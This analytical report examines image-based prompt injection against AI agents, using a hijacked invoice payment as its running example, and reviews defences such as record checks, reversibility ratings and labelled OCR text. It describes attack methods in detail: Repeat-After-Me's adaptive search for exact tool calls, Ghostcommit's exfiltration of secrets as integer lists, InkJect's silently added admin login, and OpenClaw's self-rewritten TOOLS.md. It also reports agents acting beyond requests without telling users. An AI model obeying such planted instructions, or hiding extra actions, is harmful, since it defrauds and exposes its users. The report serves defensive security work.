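An allow-list of trusted sites is only a partial answer, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). Many reputable sites have links that redirect visitors to other sites, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI instead uses a protection called Safe Url, which checks the exact address against an index of public web pages. The program that compiles the index has no access to users' conversations, so an address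 already in the index is unlikely to contain one user's secrets, and the assistant can open it automatically. For any other address, the assistant tries a different source or the user gets a warning. Parker describes a similar rule in Chrome that restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones.

This check does not apply to the payment to 9062, which involves no web address. It would help if the invoice carried a QR code and the assistant tried to open the encoded address with company data attached. It would probably also flag a supplier's genuine payment page if the supplier had created that page for a single customer. A page in the public index can still contain malicious instructions, so OpenAI treats the check as one layer among several.

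### Undoing the action

NVIDIA recommends rollback as part of the same approach, although it isn't strictly an output-level control because it happens after an action has taken effect. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes that developers rate each tool call in advance, from R0 to R4, by how far its effects can be reversed. By default, the system asks for approval at R2 and above, and it rates any call it doesn't recognise as R4.

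They set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The system must have a full record of that state, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. If an image leads the assistant to misfile the invoice, the company can probably meet all three. If it leads the assistant to add 9062 to the list of approved payees, the company can remove the entry, provided it catches the change before a payment goes out. Restoring an old copy of the whole list would also erase any suppliers that a colleague had added since. Waghmare and Sufi saw later work disappear this way when they restored files from saved copies.

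The payment itself fails two of the conditions. Someone outside the company has received the money, and the company can't take it back without help from a bank or the recipient. Waghmare and Sufi state that having a saved copy of a private file doesn't justify treating a payment as reversible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27, and notes that mechanisms for undoing outside effects such as payments are even rarer. A company would gain more by holding new payments for a day, during which it can still cancel them.

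### Comparing the account with the company's own record

The correct account number and the false one both come from the picture and reach the payment call through the same model, so a check based only on where the number came from must treat them the same way.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) includes a case that shows why refusing both is wrong. A user asks an agent to read a file of bills and pay the electricity bill. The recipient and amount come from the file, and the payment should be allowed because the user asked for a payment based on the file and the values match the bill. A check based on the same reasoning would approve the payment to 4417. It would also approve a payment to 9062 if a fraudster had printed that number in the usual place.

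ToolFence goes further by tying each argument to an approved source and checking the actual value before the call runs. In its example, a user asks for a payment based on a certain file, and a message from another source contains an instruction to use a different account. Tying the account to the file catches the change, which a check on the tool's name would miss because the agent still calls the expected payment tool. With the invoice, the approved source and the attacker's source are the same picture, so this protection fails too.

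The harness needs a number that didn't come from the invoice. Businesses already face this problem without AI, because fraudsters pose as suppliers and announce new bank details. Barclays' *Invoice Fraud* advises companies to check such a change by speaking to a contact already on file, and never to use a phone number given in the request. Waltham Forest Council's *Advice for businesses* adds that only designated employees should be able to change payment arrangements.

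The harness can apply the same principle with one comparison:

allow the payment only if account = record(payee)

Here record(payee) is the account listed for that supplier in the company's own files. For the invoice, the record has 4417 and the call has 9062, so the harness stops the payment. When the call has 4417, the payment goes ahead without a question. This check is stricter than a single list of approved accounts, which would accept a listed account belonging to a different supplier. The payee's name also comes from the picture, but an outsider would gain little by changing it, because every name in the record leads to an account the company has already approved. A dishonest supplier in the record could still inflate the amount, so the harness could also compare the amount with the purchase order.

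The comparison is reliable only if the record is correct. *Agenra* relies on the application to define its trusted lookups correctly, and warns that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text that an attacker wrote. If the assistant adds bank details to the supplier record from the invoices it processes, one altered invoice puts 9062 in the record, and every later check confirms it. The assistant should therefore have no tool that edits the record.

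A new supplier has no entry, so the harness has nothing to compare the number with. In the UK, a bank can check whether the name on an account matches the name the customer entered, which would expose 9062 if the account belonged to somebody else. The check would not help if the picture had also changed the payee's name. In that case, the payment has to wait until someone at the company confirms the details with the supplier, using contact information that didn't come from the invoice.

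## Can an image silently change the task, the permissions or the tool arguments?

How much a company needs these checks depends on how often an image would otherwise lead to a harmful action. Experiments since 2025 show that an image can add an action to the user's task and set the exact values in a tool call. An image can also help an attacker get an assistant to rewrite its own standing instructions, though the published attack of this kind also used text. Whether the change is silent varies between results, because even a visible instruction can cause an action that nobody approved and the assistant never mentions.

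### The task

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether text on a screen can give an agent a task its user never asked for. It has 306 test cases, set in working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In each case, the user makes an ordinary request, such as buying the cheapest glasses, and the agent comes across the attacker's task in a pop-up, a chat message or an email. In one example, the attacker's task is to find a file of bank details on the user's computer and use it to fill in a form. About a quarter of the malicious tasks involve only an unauthorised action, a fifth involve only a leak of private data, and the rest involve both.

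An attack counts as attempted if the agent starts the attacker's task and as completed if the agent finishes it. Three language models judged each run by majority vote. Their verdicts matched human labels 98 per cent of the time for attempts and 95 per cent of the time for completions. The table gives both rates, attempted first, for four of the eight agents.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
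|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 5.6% / 4.4% | 17.8% / 12.2% | 1.1% / 0% | 53.9% / 51.3% | 46.2% / 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 47.8% / 31.7% | 59.4% / 36.7% | 19.4% / 16.7% | 59.0% / 46.2% | 38.5% / 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser use | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98.3% | 100% / 96.5% | 23.3% / 16.7% | 41.7% / 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser use | 100% / 96.5% | 100% / 84.2% | 100% / 96.5% | 80.0% / 76.7% | 56.7% / 50.0% |

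The browser agents have the highest rates, but their results are the weakest evidence about images because these agents also process a page's HTML. The HTML contained the same text, so they may not have needed the picture. The computer-use agents work from screenshots and completed between 0 and 51 per cent of the attacks, depending on the model and the service.

Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates under computer use to Anthropic's training and to an extra layer of defences in its computer-use software. The Messenger results don't fit that explanation, because Sonnet 3.7 completed 46.2 per cent of those attacks with the extra layer and 16.7 per cent without it. The two kinds of agent also ran different sets of test cases, so the comparison is loose. The completion rates may understate the harm. An agent that uploaded a private file but failed to delete the original was counted as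 completing only part of the attacker's task, although the data had already leaked.

Attacks were much more effective when they resembled what the user had asked for. On the email service, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 96.7 per cent of cases when the user wanted replies to emails, but in only 16.7 per cent when the user wanted a summary. Replying already involves sending messages, so an extra one seems to fit the task. Cao and colleagues give a similar explanation for the low rates on the BBC site, where the user had asked only for a news summary and pop-ups are unusual. An expense assistant would presumably be more likely to make an extra payment after "pay this" than after "file this". Whether the malicious email came first or last in the inbox made no consistent difference.

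A person looking at the screen would easily have spotted most of these instructions. Cao and colleagues assume that the user has handed over the task and is not watching, so the attacks were silent only in that nobody approved the actions. Neither rate depends on whether the agent mentioned the action afterwards. But on the email service, both computer-use models recognised the attack in fewer than 16 per cent of runs, so a user would seldom have received a warning.

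In July 2026, the security vendor DeepKeep reported an attack that is harder to notice, which it named InkJect. According to IT-Online, a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website. Hidden instructions led the model to also add a member login system, with administrator credentials that would give an attacker full access to the site's back end. The developer saw no sign that the model had gone beyond the request. ThreatCluster's *DeepKeep Reveals InkJect* (2026) lists GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the affected models. DeepKeep's technology chief, Yossi Altevet, said the company had manipulated models that would flag and refuse an attack written as text.

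InkJect was silent because the instruction was hidden and the model did not mention the extra work. Anyone who reviewed the website's code could still find the login system. Whether the developer had to approve the change depends on the coding tool's settings. This is a vendor's account of one test, so it shows that such an addition is possible, but not how often it would happen.

### The tool arguments

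A login system can be useful to an attacker in many forms, but a bank transfer needs the right tool, the right field names and every digit of the account number. *Repeat-After-Me* tested whether an image could produce a call that exact.

The team took 100 document images from the DocVQA collection, each with a question about its contents, and paired each one with a different tool call, such as a money transfer or the deletion of a code repository. The system prompt described the tool and told the model to call it only if the user's request explicitly required it. The attacker could only add one line of text to the image. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the exact tool with the exact arguments, in a format that a harness would execute. If the model announced a transfer or wrote a program that would make one, the attack counted as a failure.

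Earlier attacks described what the attacker wanted and relied on the model to put that above the user's request. *Repeat-After-Me* instead targets the opening of the model's answer, because a model that has begun a particular output is usually most likely to continue it. The model can still answer the user's question afterwards, and it doesn't have to work out which call would achieve the attacker's goal. Across six models, this change raised the average success rate of a single attempt from 8.7 to 31.7 per cent, and repeated refinement against each model raised it much further.

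| Model | Best of three pixel-change methods | Written description of the goal | *Repeat-After-Me* after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 9% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 18% | 85% |

With 100 cases per model, a rate of 47 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The attack still clearly beat the earlier methods, but the identical scores for Claude and GPT-5.5 don't show that the two models are equally robust. The attack succeeded more often against three open models, at rates between 85 and 100 per cent. In one published example, a user asked GPT-5.5 a question about a financial document, and the model called a bank tool to transfer 3,000 dollars to an account named in the image.

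The written descriptions followed the style of Cao and colleagues' benchmark, where similar attacks had often worked. The drop in success is probably due partly to newer models and partly to the stricter test, because the benchmark allowed an agent to complete the attacker's task by any method.

The pixel methods did badly for a different reason. The 10 per cent on Gemini came from the covert method of Ding and colleagues, which had done far better at producing short phrases. The other two methods never produced a correct call on any model. *Repeat-After-Me* suggests that the number of possible outputs may explain this. An image classifier chooses among *K* labels, while a model with a vocabulary of *N* tokens has *N*ᴸ possible answers of length *L*. Pushing the model in roughly the right direction may be enough to change a label, but a tool call fails if a single digit is wrong.

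In a companion test, the system prompt contained a fictional person's private details and forbade the model to reveal them. The images made Claude disclose the targeted detail in 90 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini in 99 per cent. In one run, Claude answered the user's question about a document, then described the suspension of the person's nursing licence. The leak appeared in the reply to the user, so it would help an attacker only if the attacker could also see that reply, as in a shared chat channel.

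None of these experiments quite matches the invoice payment that should go to the account ending in 4417 but goes to 9062. The users in the experiments wanted no tool call, so each successful attack both added an action and determined its arguments. Chang and colleagues separate attacks that change which actions an agent takes from attacks that change only the arguments or outputs. When the employee types "pay this", the model will call the payment tool anyway, so the image has to change only the account. That may be easier, because the attacker wants almost the same action as the user. It may also be harder, because the image also contains the correct number, which is the one the user's request calls for. No published test appears to isolate this case for images.

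The headline rates are also for an attacker who knew the user's question and could try up to 1,600 versions of the text on the target model, and a supplier can do neither. When the team moved successful text to another image and a different question, it worked in 30 per cent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56 per cent on Gemini. Text developed on Claude worked in 20 per cent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39 per cent on Gemini. These figures better indicate what an outsider could achieve, and they are still high for an action that costs money.

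The team put each image in the user's message, much as an employee uploads an invoice to the expense assistant. They expect the attack to be weaker when the image arrives as a tool result, but they did not test this. Newer models have since replaced all three in the table. Anthropic reports better scores for its later models, but only for attacks in tool results, so those scores don't establish how the replacements would handle the same image in an upload.

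### Whether a person could see the instruction

The line of text in *Repeat-After-Me* was normally easy to see. To test how much the attack depended on that, the team varied the strip behind the text from solid black, which gave the highest contrast, to a shade that almost matched the page.

| Shade of the strip | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (solid black) | 47% | 47% | 85% |
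| 102 | 40% | 40% | 77% |
| 128 | 26% | 30% | 82% |
| 178 | 0% | 13% | 82% |
| 200 | 0% | 7% | 82% |
| 238 (almost the page colour) | 0% | 0% | 77% |

At the faintest setting, the attack never worked on Claude or GPT-5.5, but it still worked in 77 per cent of cases on Gemini. Shrinking the text to 8 pixels high cut success to 7 per cent on Claude and 5 per cent on GPT-5.5, but only to 76 per cent on Gemini. Moving the text away from the top of the page cut success to at most 18 per cent on Claude and 14 per cent on GPT-5.5, while Gemini still made the attacker's call in 36 to 63 per cent of cases.

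The trade-off that *Image-based Prompt Injection* described, between hiding text from people and getting a model to follow it, therefore holds for Claude and GPT-5.5 but hardly at all for Gemini. Something besides the ability to read faint text probably contributes to this difference. Claude and GPT-5.5 may have failed to read the faint line, or they may have read it and treated it as suspicious. We can't tell which from the success rates.

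An image can therefore probably make Gemini produce an exact tool call without the user seeing the instruction. This is uncertain because the team measured the text's contrast but did not ask anyone whether they could see it. In this test, they also did not require the model to avoid mentioning the call, and they counted calls, not completed actions. A harness that required approval before every transfer would have stopped all the transfers here, whatever the contrast.

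### The permissions

Most of these attacks used authority that the assistant already had. GPT-5.5 could call the bank tool before the image arrived, and the image only led it to do so at the wrong time. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, a configuration file had already approved every call to Zapier. An attack gains authority only if the assistant can afterwards do something that it could not, or would not, do before.

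The Ghostcommit attack on code review shows that an attacker can do serious damage without gaining any authority. Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga developed it in the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, which published it on July 11, 2026. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how it works. An attacker proposes a change to a software project. The change adds a file of coding conventions, called AGENTS.md, and an image that the file refers to. Human reviewers rarely open images, and AI review tools such as Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit skip them by default. After the project accepts the change, nothing happens until a developer asks a coding agent for routine code. The agent then reads the conventions, opens the image and copies the project's passwords and keys into the new code as a list of whole numbers. Programs that scan code for leaked secrets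 don't turn such lists back into text, but the attacker can do so as soon as the code is public.

The attack depends more on inattention than on concealment. Chattopadhyay and Ediga examined 6,480 proposed changes to 300 busy public projects and found that 73 per cent of those accepted had received no substantive review from a person or a program. According to Hyrax (2026), the image passed review even when the researchers labelled it as an attack in plain words that anyone who opened it could have read. The theft was harder to notice, because the agent delivered the code the developer had asked for and presented the numbers as a record of where the code came from. A developer might approve that code without recognising what was in it, so an approval step might not have helped.

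The results varied with the harness. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets in two coding tools, Cursor and Antigravity, but refused in Claude Code. Every model tested in Claude Code refused, and the researchers concluded that the harness influenced the outcome more than the model did. NSFOCUS goes further, interpreting the results to mean that the tools' security design matters more than the model's alignment.

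Ghostcommit is good evidence that a model's robustness in one product does not carry over to another, but it does not test output-level controls. In Claude Code, Sonnet read the same conventions and refused, explaining that it would be inappropriate to send out secrets. The refusal came from the model, and Malwarebytes does not describe a permission rule that blocked the agent from opening the file of keys. The harness may have made the difference through the instructions it placed around the task or how it handled project files.

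The image also relied on the conventions file, an ordinary text file that gave the picture's contents the standing of a project rule. Chang and colleagues call this a multi-payload attack, because separate inputs each supply a part, and they warn that a filter that inspects each input on its own may find nothing wrong. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness without images when they tested eleven text-based attacks on five automated code-review and maintenance workflows from four AI providers. The most serious flaw was that some workflows loaded configuration files from a stranger's proposed change before anyone had accepted it, and treated them as instructions from the operator.

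The OpenClaw experiment in *Repeat-After-Me* comes closest to an image that changes permissions. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can connect to a chat service such as Discord. When it starts, the harness loads several files, including TOOLS.md, into the system prompt, so the model gives their contents the highest authority. The attacker, an ordinary member of the chat channel, tried to get the agent to overwrite one of these files with a sentence permitting something the owner had not authorised, such as running commands from a certain web address.

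OpenClaw wraps strangers' messages in warnings, which worked fairly well against text. After 1,600 rounds of refinement, text-only attacks succeeded in 32 per cent of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and never on GPT-5.5. Sending an image with the text raised the success rate to 100 per cent on Gemini and 90 per cent on GPT-5.5. The text imitated a break in the conversation, so what followed seemed to come from the agent's owner. The experiment shows that adding an image can defeat warnings that hold up against text alone, but the team reported no result for the image without the text, so we don't know whether the image would have been enough.

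Those rates come from a simulated version of OpenClaw. The team then sent one of the images and a message to a real OpenClaw agent in a private container with made-up data. The agent overwrote TOOLS.md, then downloaded and ran a script when the attacker asked it to in a follow-up message. The new sentence in TOOLS.md becomes part of the system prompt every time the agent starts, until somebody notices and removes it.

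*Repeat-After-Me* describes this as a rise from the lowest level of privilege to the highest. That is true of the sentence, which began in a stranger's message and ended up in the system prompt. But the harness's own rules did not change. OpenClaw could already write to those files and run commands, and only written instructions kept it from doing so at a stranger's request. If the harness had enforced that restriction in software and kept its rules where the model could not write, the new sentence could have changed what the agent attempted but not what it was able to do. The company's supplier record needs the same protection.

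This kind of change can also get past some of the better defences. A system that tracks untrusted content can stop a stranger's message from triggering a sensitive action in the same session. But Chang and colleagues point out that a malicious rule, once stored by the agent, may return in a later session as trusted guidance, with no record of where it came from. They conclude that defending against such attacks requires separate controls on what an agent may write to its memory and reuse.

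Of the measured attacks, this is the one the agent disclosed least. An attempt counted as a success only if the model produced the tool call and nothing else, so the agent posted no message in the channel that revealed it. Nobody had to approve the change either, because OpenClaw's default configuration let the agent overwrite the file without asking. However, other people in the channel could see the image and the accompanying message. An attacker could remove most of the evidence by deleting both afterwards, but the instruction would have been visible until then.

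### Laboratory demonstrations and attacks in use

Researchers carried out every image attack described so far. Cao and colleagues used imitation websites, and most of the *Repeat-After-Me* results come from a model that was given a tool description but no working tool. Ghostcommit, the single OpenClaw run and the attacks on Gemini CLI and the Comet browser are more convincing because they involved real products, but they had no real victims. Brave, which found the attack on Comet, warns that someone signed in to a bank or an email account could lose money or private data just by asking an AI browser to summarise a Reddit post.

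People use text-based prompt injection outside the laboratory. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reports indirect injections on the live web, typically placed in a page's HTML, users' posts, metadata or comments. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes others that the security company Forcepoint found on public websites. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) studies text on GitHub that is addressed to AI agents and hidden from people. This works because most agents receive a page's raw source, including parts that GitHub never displays.

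There seems to be no public report of anyone using an image in this way to rob or spy on a real user. Attackers may have little need for images while text is easier to use and still works. Investigators may also be missing attacks, since searching the source code of web pages will find hidden text but not words inside a picture. Nobody properly reviewed 73 per cent of accepted changes, which makes it hard to dismiss the possibility of missed attacks, at least in code. The lack of reports suggests that such attacks are uncommon, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they happen.

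### A test of all three senses together

The existing results cannot be combined into a rate for silent changes, because each covers a different part of the problem. Multiplying them would not work either. On Claude Opus 4.7, for example, 47 per cent of the attacks succeeded with clear text, but none succeeded with text faint enough to escape notice, so the chance of a success that nobody sees is far lower than the two separate rates would suggest. The quantity to measure is

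silent rate = (trials in which the attacker's change took effect and was unseen, unmentioned and unapproved) / (all trials)

For the expense assistant, the trials would use current models in a finished product, with its default permissions and a payment tool connected to dummy accounts. The attacker would control only the invoice and would prepare it without knowing the employee's exact request. Half of the requests would be to file the invoice and half to pay it. The researchers would separately count extra payments, changed accounts or amounts, and new entries in the payee list, since the evidence for each is so different. They would also run every invoice without the planted instruction, because a model sometimes misreads a digit even without an attack.

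People who process invoices for a living would look at each image and report anything odd, so the researchers wouldn't have to guess from contrast what a person would notice. The researchers would then check whether the assistant's reply mentioned the change and whether the harness had asked for approval. They would also run the same images both as uploads and as tool results to see whether the recent improvements in Claude extend to images from the user.

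The number of trials also matters, because an attack that fails in all *n* independent trials could still have a true success rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 per cent confidence level. *Repeat-After-Me* tested 100 cases per model, so even if every attack failed, the true rate could be about 3 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials for each kind of change.

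## Can screening and training be relied on by themselves?

If a company could trust its filter, or its model's training, to stop every malicious invoice, it would need few checks on payments. Such a defence would have to hold up against an attacker who keeps trying, without blocking instructions the assistant should follow, such as those on a form the user wants filled in.

### Seven defences against ready-made images

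*Repeat-After-Me* tested seven simple defences, one at a time, on the models it had attacked. Two were rules in the system prompt, two degraded the image, and three supplied OCR text alongside the image in the ways described earlier. The table shows how often the models still made the attacker's exact tool call.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
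| Rule to treat words in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Rule to call tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| OCR text with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full OCR text, labelled as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

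No defence brought the attack's success rate close to zero on all three models. Labelled OCR text worked best overall, leaving success rates of 21, 6 and 5 per cent. Halving the resolution nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but the attack still worked more than half the time on Gemini. This fits the earlier finding that Gemini followed instructions in very small text and GPT-5.5 mostly did not.

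Removing the suspected injection from the OCR text, the closest of the seven to a real filter, helped less than keeping the injection and labelling it. The model received the planted line in the image either way, so most of the benefit seems to come from telling the model what not to trust. How much that helps depends on the model. The rule about tools cut the rate on Claude from 47 to 8 per cent but barely affected GPT-5.5, so a company that tested the rule on Claude and then switched to GPT-5.5 would lose nearly all of the rule's protection without noticing.

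These figures probably overstate how well the defences work, because the team optimised the images against undefended models and did not adapt them afterwards. An attacker who knew that the harness halved the resolution could try a shorter line in larger type. The team also measured only attacks, so the table doesn't show whether the models could still read the right account number from a blurred invoice.

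### Who can afford 1,600 attempts

An adaptive attacker revises the attack based on how the system responds. *Repeat-After-Me* used a language model as the attacker. At each step, the attacker model wrote 32 versions of the planted line, the target model answered all of them, and a judge model scored the answers. The best version became the starting point for the next step. The search stopped at the first success or after 50 steps (1,600 queries).

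Many searches ended much sooner. The median successful search took one step on Gemini, 12 on GPT-5.5 and 17 on Claude, or at most 544 queries on any of the three. But the attacker did need to search on the more robust models. When the attacker only tried 32 phrasings that had worked before, without refining them, the attack succeeded in 75 per cent of cases on Gemini and 6 per cent on each of the other two.

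The team describes its API costs as substantial, as they would be for hundreds of cases on six models. A fraudster needs only one good image. For a rough idea of the price, thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, lists Anthropic's strongest public model at 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens. If each query used 5,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, the full search would cost

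1,600 × (5,000 × $8 + 300 × $40) / 1,000,000 ≈ $83

The attacker also has to pay for the models that write and score the candidates, and a target that reasons at length costs more because it produces more output. A few hundred dollars should still cover everything. That is a poor investment for one invoice of 480 pounds, but the attacker can reuse the text. At the 30 per cent transfer rate given earlier for GPT-5.5, ten altered invoices of that size would bring in about 1,440 pounds on average if nothing else stopped the payments.

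Cost therefore does little to stop an attacker, and lack of access to the company's system does somewhat more. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. An outsider cannot easily copy the company's system prompt, its filter or the employee's request. But anyone can rent the same model and practise on it, and the company would then see only the finished invoice. The model's provider might notice 1,600 similar queries, though the attacker could avoid this by practising on an open model and accepting a lower success rate.

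### When attackers adapt to the defence

Nobody has yet repeated the image tests with attackers who adapt to each defence, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is a thorough study of this kind for text. It covers 12 published defences, some meant to stop users from extracting forbidden content and the rest to stop prompt injection. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers chose and tuned an attack for each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

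Two of the defences resemble the labelled OCR text, since they mark off part of the input or repeat the user's request after the untrusted part. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an adaptive search raised the success rate above 95 per cent. Against a model trained specifically to resist injection, the rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Three of four filters let through more than 90 per cent of the attacks, and the fourth let through 71 per cent. Known-answer detection, which gives a model a secret word to repeat, failed in every case.

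The attackers had advantages that a dishonest supplier would lack. The search against the filters received each filter's confidence score, for instance, and the team set no tight limit on computing power because it wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. The models are also old now. The 95 per cent rate therefore doesn't predict how often an attack hidden in an invoice would succeed against a current assistant, but the study does show that a score near zero on a fixed list of attacks means little. The labelled OCR text has so far been tested only on a fixed set of images.

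Adding more filters might not solve the problem, since Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of them. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, and they do not rule out better training. They think the trained defences failed because they were trained on a fixed set of attacks. In earlier research on image classifiers, the training that worked generated new attacks against the model as it learned. A laboratory that does the same for prompt injection may get much better results than these defences did.

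Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses that people find. Nasr and colleagues ran a public contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of the scenarios, their automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the participants collectively succeeded in all.

### What one success rate leaves out

In February 2026, Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on how often repeated attacks succeed against Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since replaced several times. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. When the attacker could make up to 200 attempts and refine the attack between them, at least one succeeded in 78.6 per cent of the scenarios.

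Suppose that every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, whatever the scenario and whatever had happened before. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.178 and *n* = 8, this is 1 − 0.822⁸, or about 79 per cent. The attacker should have reached the published figure after eight attempts and almost certainly broken every scenario by 200, but more than a fifth of the scenarios withstood all 200 attempts. The percentages match a test of 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic gave for its later version. If there were 14, the attacker broke 11 and failed to break three.

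Some scenarios are probably far harder to attack than others, which would explain why every attempt failed in three of them. The attacker could instead have got stuck on one unproductive idea, since attempts in the same scenario are not fully independent. That is less likely because it was designed to learn from its failures, which should have made later attempts more successful. If the true success rate in those three scenarios was zero, the other 11 must have averaged about 23 per cent to give 17.8 per cent overall, and some of those 11 were presumably much easier than others.

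An average success rate doesn't show how successful attacks are spread across situations. One assistant might follow 10 per cent of attacks in every situation, while another follows all attacks in one situation out of ten and none in the rest. The average success rate of attacks is 10 per cent for both. After 20 attempts in each situation, an attacker would have broken the first assistant in about 88 per cent of situations and the second in only 10 per cent. The second is safer unless the company uses it in the one vulnerable situation, where a single altered invoice is enough. A published average doesn't show whether paying invoices is that situation.

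The Opus 4.6 figures also cover screening and training together. Anthropic's added safeguards, again mainly classifiers, helped much more against an attacker with one attempt than against one with many. They cut the success rate for one attempt from 17.8 to 9.7 per cent, but the attacker still broke 57.1 per cent of the scenarios within 200 attempts.

### Comparing old and new tests

Anthropic's newer models have far lower rates. In July 2026, Opus 5 with thinking had a single-attempt rate of 0.54 per cent. All the successful attacks were in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5 per cent of attempts succeeded. Opus 4.8 had failed in seven of the 14. Anthropic had said in February that it would use the stronger attacker in all later reports, so the drop in failed scenarios from 11 to seven to one looks like real progress in training. The comparison is not exact, because Gray Swan keeps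 developing its attacker and the published material doesn't establish that the scenarios stayed the same.

Attack success rates depend on the attacker as much as on the model. On an earlier version of the same test, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, even after 200 attempts. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker, which broke each model in 78.6 per cent of scenarios. In browser tests without safeguards, the success rate rose similarly, from 0.29 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.6 in February to 31.5 per cent against the later Opus 4.8 in July. The newer model may be somewhat weaker, but the main reason for the hundredfold difference is probably that the July test replaced Anthropic's automated attacks with ones written by professional red-teamers.

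Some conditions make laboratory tests harder than real use. In the graphical test of Opus 4.6, the attacker had been optimised against Claude, the model always came across the injection, and the scenarios were simplified. Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in practice. But an attacker can send the same image to thousands of companies, so a success rate that looks negligible for one invoice may still make the attack worthwhile.

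New models don't always resist prompt injection better than their predecessors. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking it, and finds comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A company that relies on training has to retest each time its supplier changes the model.

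### Signs that an assistant should follow

An assistant could resist every attacker, however persistent, by ignoring all writing in pictures, but it would also miss useful signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* examines this trade-off. A sign reading "turn right" helps a self-driving car when the road ahead is blocked, is irrelevant when it points to a car park, and is dangerous when somebody has put it up to send the car off a cliff. The paper calls the difficulty of telling these cases apart "trust boundary confusion".

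It counts a sign as helpful if following it keeps the agent's plan within safety rules, even when the user asked for something else. A sign is misleading if it leads the agent away from what the user wanted or makes its plan unsafe. The team tested seven models on image editing and simulated household tasks. A helpful sign might say that a picture was under copyright or that an appliance was out of use. A misleading one might ask for a different edit or tell a robot to throw away a credit card. A model counted as following the sign if its plan resembled the sign's instruction more than the user's.

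The table compares the models with no defence and with the defence that the team proposes, which the next paragraphs describe.

| Model | Misleading signs followed, no defence | Helpful signs followed, no defence | Misleading, proposed defence | Helpful, proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
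| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

GPT-5 would get a perfect score on a test that counted only successful attacks, but mostly because it ignored signs in general. It also disregarded more than 96 per cent of the helpful signs, although it could read them.

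The team also tested six existing defences and concluded that all of them discard useful cues. The clearest case is the strictest defence, a filter that removes every instruction it finds in an image. It stopped a GPT-4o image editor from following any sign, misleading or helpful, in all seven styles tested. Ordinary OCR also lost many helpful signs. For the simplest style, the share of helpful signs the editor followed fell from 56 to 34 per cent.

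The conclusion is too broad for the others, though. When a vision-language model transcribed the signs instead, the share of helpful signs followed rose to 71 per cent, while the share of misleading signs followed fell from 8 to 2 per cent. JPEG compression and reduced colour depth appear to remove nearly all the helpful cues, but the cues in that test were pixel changes calculated to push the model towards a safe action. Nobody posts real warnings in that form, so a company loses nothing by removing such cues.

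The team's own defence uses three model calls. The first lists every instruction or symbol in the image. The second compares the list with the user's request and a set of safety rules, then classifies the sign as helpful or misleading. If the sign is helpful, the third call plans from it and leaves out the user's request. If it is misleading, the third call includes an instruction to ignore it. With this defence, the four commercial models still followed over 95 per cent of the helpful signs, and all seven models followed about 3 per cent or less of the misleading ones.

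The first two calls are both necessary. With only the call that lists the signs, Gemini followed 36 per cent of the misleading ones, up from 5.5 per cent, presumably because the list drew attention to them. Gemini and Claude followed almost no signs, misleading or not, when the team used only the call that judges them.

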